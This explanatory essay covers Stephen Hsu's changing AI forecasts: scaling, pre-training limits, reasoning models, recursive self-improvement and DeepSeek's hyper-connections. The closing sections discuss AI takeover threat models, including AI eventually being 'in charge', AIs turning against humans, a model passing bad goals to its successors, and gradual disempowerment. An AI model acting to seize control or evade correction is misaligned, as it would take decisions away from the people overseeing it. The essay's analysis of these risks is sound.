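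His argument combined different kinds of progress. Training computation was growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year (half an order of magnitude). Better algorithms got more from each unit of computation, which added about the same again. Together they made a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. He also included what he called unhobbling, which means removing limits that keep a model from using its abilities, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent.

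In *China/US Super Intelligence Race, 2027 AGI, & The Return of History*, his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner guessed that a 10-gigawatt computing cluster might cost a couple of hundred billion dollars. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports that he considered electricity a tighter limit than investment, but thought the United States could solve the problem with natural gas. He expected the American and Chinese governments to recognise what was at stake within a few years and put huge resources into a race.

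Hsu objected mainly to Aschenbrenner's manner. As Hsu remembered it, Aschenbrenner talked with extreme confidence but, when pressed, gave his scenario about a 20 percent chance. Hsu found this "off putting", because a physicist giving a talk would not normally sound so sure of anything less than about 95 percent likely. Hsu had a point, since an audience that hears only the confident version will plan for the wrong odds. But he was not always careful himself, and used both "for sure" and "probably" in one sentence about superintelligence in 20 to 30 years.

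Someone could also give the whole scenario a low probability and still give AGI by 2027 a much higher one. If AGI by then had a 50 percent chance, and a government-led race had a 40 percent chance of following, the chance of both would be 20 percent. Hsu was most doubtful about the race. He saw no sign that either government would spend anything like 1 percent of GDP on superintelligence, and he didn't expect that to change within a year or two. Two years later, the leading American labs were still private companies preparing to sell shares. He also thought Aschenbrenner more or less assumed China would be far behind, though the essay's summary describes China as still competitive.

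### What happened to pre-training

The evidence on pre-training, the first stage of training on general text, soon began to favour Hsu. OpenAI's next large model was called Orion internally. Anonymous staff told reporters that it matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. But *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that the new generation of models as a whole fell short of expectations, despite more parameters, data and computing power. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

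GPT-5 came out that summer, but it is a poor test of Hsu's odds. Continuing the old pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, and Transformer reports that OpenAI broke with that pattern. So the company never took the step whose size Hsu and the Google researcher had been trying to predict.

Hsu's explanation of the cause is harder to assess. A shortage of good text would explain the results, and AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of claims about AI, had also reported signs that developers were reaching the limit of the available text. But it noted that developers were under strong pressure to make models smaller too. A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it, so it may prefer a small model even when it has enough text for a large one. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without knowing each model's size, training data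 and loss, which the leading labs generally keep secret.

### What the forecast left out

Two months after Hsu's July episode, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Engineers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, each attempt changes the parameters θ by η(r − r̄)∇log p(y|x). Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, η is the step size, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average of r over the attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, r − r̄ is 0.9 for that attempt and −0.1 for each failure.

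This partly avoids the shortage of text. The model writes its own training material, and the checker adds information the model didn't have by marking which attempts were right. Hsu had expected synthetic data to be worse than human writing, which is a reasonable expectation when nobody checks the data. Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming, and much harder for tasks such as choosing a good research question. Hsu had noticed how much work researchers were putting into human feedback and the later stages of training, but he described it as a grind and didn't estimate how much progress it might bring. In 2026 he credited post-training with much of the models' progress.

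Because of this progress, a disappointing release was weak evidence about AGI. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* disputes the claim that GPT-5 had disproved imminent AGI, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who still thought in August 2025 that things were "pretty well on track". Anthropic benefits from that belief, but the objection doesn't depend on Clark's opinion. GPT-5 could not show that larger pre-training runs had stopped working, because OpenAI hadn't attempted one on the old scale.

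Better training methods can also make up for a shortage of text. The constants in the Chinchilla formula describe one architecture trained in one way on one kind of text, so a different method could change them. If a new method halved the constant B, the data term would halve too. Getting the same reduction from more text would take 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many tokens, slightly more than the tenfold increase that Hsu thought would be so hard to find. He discussed small changes to the transformer and the possibility of a radically better replacement. But he didn't allow, as Aschenbrenner had from the start, for a long series of modest improvements that could add up to as large a gain as a replacement would bring.

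Hsu may still be right that AGI needs a new idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said something similar in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, although he runs a company that has raised $3 billion on the promise of research. But needing a new idea doesn't mean AGI is decades away. GPT-4 came out less than six years after Google researchers published the transformer. If somebody found an equally important design in 2030 and it developed at the same speed, it would reach a comparable stage by 2036, eight years before the earliest date in Hsu's range.

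## Recursive self-improvement and the question of a fast takeoff

The search for a better architecture could go much faster if AI did it. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI designs and tests better AI, which then does the same with less and less human help. In summer 2026 Hsu thought this was close, and said people could possibly see "really significant RSI activity in the next year or two", meaning by about summer 2028. RSI could cause a fast takeoff, which is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. But RSI could also run slowly, and Hsu's date is only for RSI, not for a fast takeoff.

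### How his view changed

In 2023 Hsu left open how fast a takeoff would be. He described a scenario to the SuperFocus engineers that he thought was plausible, in which people perhaps five or ten years from now use assistants much better than GPT-4 to build the next AI, and then use that AI to build one nobody understands. Ryan, whom Hsu had taken for a sceptic, called a fast takeoff very likely. In Ryan's view extra intelligence is of little use in most work, since even the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have run a coffee shop ten times better than anyone else. But he thought it would keep helping in subjects like linear algebra, the mathematics used to build neural networks. Hsu didn't say whether he agreed.

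A year later Hsu called runaway improvement within the next few years "kind of implausible", and in July 2025 he said a fast takeoff wasn't realistic. He had talked to dozens of researchers at the leading labs, and none of them believed in AGI by 2027. He gave less weight to the views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because Amodei was always raising money. He also argued that a transformer can't learn a lasting lesson during a conversation, whereas a confused graduate student can have a sudden realisation in Hsu's office and go off to do useful work.

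Hsu had made the same complaint earlier in 2025 to Misha Laskin, a physicist who had worked on Google's Gemini models. Hsu said that when he pointed out a model's faulty reasoning, it repeated the same argument, and that on research problems it mostly gave the consensus of the literature. He also suspected that training models to reason changed their behaviour without making the underlying network stronger. As evidence, he cited a graph from the Chinese lab DeepSeek showing a model's mathematics scores rising quickly and then seeming to level off.

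Laskin replied that such curves are usually log-linear, meaning the score after n training steps is roughly a + b log₁₀ n. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the score by b, and raising it by b again takes another 9,000 steps. On an ordinary graph the curve appears to level off, although each tenfold increase in training still adds the same amount to the score. Laskin expected superintelligent language models in some areas of knowledge work within a couple of years, but Hsu didn't endorse that date.

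Hsu ended a January 2026 episode, *Polygenics and Machine SuperIntelligence*, with predictions for the year, but its published notes don't list them. By the summer he was talking about recursive self-improvement arriving within a year or two.

The earlier statements don't directly contradict this. "The next few years", counted from mid-2024, runs to about 2027, so RSI in 2028 would fit both forecasts. In July 2025 Hsu rejected the idea of a sudden jump, and in summer 2026 he didn't predict one. But his view had changed a lot. In 2024 the need for new architectures was his main reason for expecting a long wait, and two years later it was part of his case for rapid progress.

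### Why AI might be able to improve itself

AI does a large share of the labs' programming, but Hsu doesn't count this as self-improvement. He had heard that the code that trains even a huge LLM may be only a few hundred lines long, because standard libraries handle most of the computation, which is mostly matrix multiplication. Faster programming helps with preparing data and running tests, but he thinks the bottlenecks are data and architecture.

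The data for post-training come largely from people. Hsu described a cottage industry of professors, postdocs and other scientists who are paid to solve problems and write down their thinking. He called this brute force and said that ideally models would improve by reasoning and checking among themselves. Researchers at the labs had told him that the brute-force approach was still working and that they saw no slowdown, and he expected that to last for at least another year or so. His podcast carries job advertisements for friends at Mechanize, which sells training environments to the labs, so he is well placed to hear about this work but not neutral about it.

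Software could replace some of these experts. An LLM could use a program like Mathematica, which does algebra and calculus, or Lean, which checks proofs, to produce results that are known to be right, and train on them. This would be most useful in fields where a program can check the answer. In other fields the labs would still need experts, and there may be fewer in future. Hsu knew of university departments that had discussed admitting fewer PhD students because professors could get so much done with AI.

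Hsu guessed that the best possible architecture might be ten or a hundred times more efficient than today's with the same computing power. Searching for it resembles research in physics and mathematics, because researchers have to work out how information moves through a network and how training changes the network, then write code to test their ideas. He therefore expects a model that is good at physics research to be good at improving AI. Laskin's experience offers some support for this, since he told Hsu that AI was a lot easier to pick up than physics.

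In Hsu's scenario, a model proposes a change to its own architecture and tests it by training a small network with the change, perhaps one with eight billion parameters. If this network beats an unchanged one trained on the same amount of data, the model builds the change into its successor. The successor should be better at proposing changes, so each improvement should help produce the next. Hsu complains that models can't learn during a conversation, but this process gives them another way to improve, because each new version is built using what the previous one found.

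Hsu's view differs from the one he held in 2024 because he now imagines AI proposing most of the new designs, with cheap tests first. In 2024 he imagined people proposing radical designs and spending perhaps a billion dollars to train each one. In both cases he assumes that much better architectures exist, which is a reason to expect delay if people have to find them but gives AI room to improve if it can find them itself.

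But the newer argument has a gap. In 2023 and 2024 Hsu thought the single network he called true AGI would probably need major breakthroughs, while his RSI scenario begins with smaller efficiency improvements. Many of those might add up to a breakthrough, or they might only produce a very efficient transformer that still lacks whatever true AGI needs.

### DeepSeek's hyper-connections

As an example of a change that an AI might soon make, Hsu cites manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which he says DeepSeek used in its V4 model. An ordinary transformer passes information from layer to layer but also has a channel that runs past the layers, so a later layer can use an earlier one's output. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed, widen this channel into several parallel streams and let the network learn how to mix them. Hsu says the idea looked good but made training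 unstable, so nobody took it very far until DeepSeek found a mathematical way to stabilise training.

For example, suppose there are two streams, a and b, and every layer adds a tenth of each stream's value to the other, so the new values are a + 0.1b and b + 0.1a. If they start at 3 and 1, they become 3.1 and 1.3, and their total rises from 4 to 4.4. The total grows by 10 percent at every layer, so after 60 layers it is about 1,200. The numbers that gradient descent uses to adjust the network grow in the same way as they pass back through the layers.

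DeepSeek solved this by requiring that the mixing weights are never negative and that every row and column of the mixing matrix adds up to 1. In the example, the new values might be 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b. The streams then go from 3 and 1 to 2.8 and 1.2, and their total stays at 4 however many layers there are. Because each row adds up to 1, every new value is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. Because each column also adds up to 1, the same limit applies to the numbers that pass backwards. Each layer still adds its own output to the streams, but the mixing no longer makes them grow.

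Hsu described the constraint slightly differently, saying that the squares of the numbers in each row and column had to add up to 1. That wouldn't keep the streams from growing. If all four mixing weights are 0.707, the squares in each row and column add up to 1, but two streams that both start at 1 become 1.41 after one layer and about a billion after 60. The mistake doesn't affect his main point that DeepSeek combined ideas already in the literature on neural networks and linear algebra. He considers this a completely different kind of innovation from Einstein's special relativity.

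He argued that there are far too many such combinations for all the labs together to test. If a design has three parts, with 10, 20 and 30 options, there are 6,000 versions. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, which matches Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Testing all 6,000 versions would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the usual estimate for GPT-4. A big lab could do that, but it couldn't test the ten billion versions of a design that had ten parts with ten options each. AI would be most useful here for judging which few dozen versions are worth testing.

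### Can AI have new ideas?

Hsu has tried this kind of research himself. In October 2025 he wrote a paper on nonlinear modifications of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and has said that its main ideas came from GPT. He submitted it to the journal Physics Letters B under his own name. After the journal accepted it, he published a companion paper explaining how he had written it.

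The referees therefore couldn't mark the paper down for using AI. But they were judging work that Hsu had selected and checked, so we can't tell from their approval how well GPT would have done alone, or how many bad ideas he threw away. Hsu got a lot of pushback, which he attributed mainly to people disliking AI's involvement. He still believes the paper is correct, but he isn't an impartial judge of his own work, and a correct paper may still add little.

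He wrote it by having one copy of the model generate ideas and another check them. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and the checker passes 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, nine right answers and nine wrong ones would pass, so only half of the answers that pass would be right. A second, independent check would leave about eight right and one wrong. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check may help much less.

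By summer 2026 Hsu was interested in much larger teams of agents. He thought there might be a phase transition, in which a large enough team working together in the right way can suddenly do things no smaller group can. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which needed theorists, engineers and experimenters. He also cited a talk by Noam Brown of OpenAI, who pointed out that existing tests don't measure what large teams can do, because running them takes so long. This makes RSI harder to predict, since a lab could get a much better AI researcher by reorganising models it already has. Hsu expected to know much more within a year.

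He was less sure that models could have wholly new ideas. He cited an AI result on a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The result looked amazing, but experts could later see it as a combination of ideas from two distant fields. He said that until a model produced something completely new, it was clearly not as good as the best human mathematicians. He added that most human mathematicians haven't done so either, and he sympathised with Terence Tao's suggestion that human research is mostly recombination too.

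Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed the same result in an interview in July 2026. He found it impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related, which gave mathematicians new ideas to import. But he said that mathematics also involves choosing which questions are interesting and occasionally inventing a whole new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord said AI had not yet shown that kind of creativity, though he thought it might in time. His standard is higher than Hsu's, since a proof could contain a completely new idea without founding a new field.

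RSI may not even need this much originality, because Hsu's scenario requires only good combinations of existing ideas. But it does require judging whether an architecture that works in a small network will work in one a hundred times larger. Mathematics doesn't test this skill, and a model can't check such a judgment as easily as it can check a proof with Lean.

### What could slow it down

Hyper-connections show how a small test can mislead. In the earlier example, the signal grows by 10 percent per layer, so it becomes about three times as large in a 12-layer network but about 300 times as large in a 60-layer one. A model that tested the idea only on the 12-layer network might not detect the problem. It would have to test several sizes and identify the trend, and the larger tests use much more computing power.

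Computing power could also limit RSI. A million copies of an AI researcher could propose a million experiments in an afternoon, but they would still have to wait for chips to run them. More efficient designs reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Hsu said that RSI would speed up progress only if there were enough money, electricity and chips.

Ord argued in the same interview that RSI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He agrees with Hsu that programming may not be the bottleneck, but he said that AI hadn't yet shown that it could decide which experiments to run, spot the important conceptual problems or invent new architectures. Hsu's DeepSeek example partly answers this objection, because a better architecture can come from combining known ideas, and the Erdős result suggests that AI can do that. Ord also argued that even AI with every human research skill might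 face problems that get harder as fast as it improves, so that progress levels off.

Whether RSI leads to a fast takeoff depends on how quickly the research gets harder. In a simple model, suppose AI does all the research and works twice as fast each time its efficiency doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. The doublings get faster only if this factor is below two. Hsu gave no estimate of it, so his argument supports RSI much better than it supports a fast takeoff.

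Ord still considers an intelligence explosion credible. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038, and his 80 percent range is from about three years away to more than 100. He also thinks RSI would be dangerous even without an explosion, because AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and a model with bad goals could pass them on to its successors.

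### How to tell whether it has started

Hsu proposed watching for models to start improving faster and faster. Ordinary test scores don't show this well because they can't go above 100 percent. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent may have improved more than one that goes from 40 to 60. Hsu himself noted that fewer and fewer tests still leave room for higher scores.

Figures on how much of a lab's research AI does wouldn't show the bend either, because they measure help with research, not how quickly the models improve as a result. If agents could do half of a lab's research work instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go at most twice as fast. Agents' success rates could also exaggerate the gain, since researchers have reason to give them tasks that agents do well.

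The term RSI is also being used more loosely. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which they already do. When OpenAI published a report on how its own researchers use coding agents, he joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI". Hsu predicts that models will find and test improvements largely by themselves, which is more demanding. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, which falls within his forecast window. The company has an obvious interest in sounding close to that goal, but the target provides a fairly clear test of his forecast.

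### Losing control

Hsu expects humans to lose control of the planet eventually, whether or not takeoff is fast. In 2023 he said, without giving a date, that it seemed inevitable that AI would one day be in charge, and that people should hope it happens "in a nice way". He suggested that AI might put humans somewhere pleasant, or that the two might merge.

He had told researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, that alignment could not be solved. He argued that nobody can constrain something much smarter than people because nobody can predict what it will do. He compared such an intelligence to a chaotic system, in which a tiny disturbance leads to completely different behaviour, and to his own teenagers. But people can know a lot about a chaotic system without predicting every detail. For example, they know that July in Michigan will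 be warmer than January, even though they can't forecast the temperature on a particular day next year. Even Hsu thought engineers should try to nudge AI towards being safer.

Rahul argued that many superintelligent AIs were unlikely to all turn against humans at once. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of turning, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. His argument therefore works only if the other AIs can stop any that turn. Recursive self-improvement would also make the AIs less independent, because many models could inherit the same fault from one earlier model.

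Hsu sounded more worried in *Dreamers and Doomers*, a 2026 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He said he didn't want machines that could think better than he could, especially ones that might improve themselves, and that delaying them might be wise. He spoke of "tail risk", a term for unlikely disasters, but said he wasn't claiming the probability was small. He uses this language for audiences like generals and business leaders, who might dismiss anything stranger. Ngo thought it was misleading because it suggests that life will probably go on as normal, whereas he thought superintelligence would almost certainly make the world very strange.

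The interview was part of a documentary that Hsu is making with Lei Huang and John Greer. They first called it *Dreamers and Doomers*, after the people who want to build AI as fast as possible and those who fear it will kill everyone. They changed the title to *Machine God*, partly because many of the "doomers" found the word insulting. By summer 2026 they had a rough cut of about 100 minutes, paid for almost entirely with their own money.

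Hsu wants the film to explain RSI and existential risk to powerful people, who in his experience worry more about their children not finding jobs or data centers harming the environment. The film also covers gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more important decisions to AI until they no longer run society. That could happen even if each doubling of AI's abilities took longer than the last.
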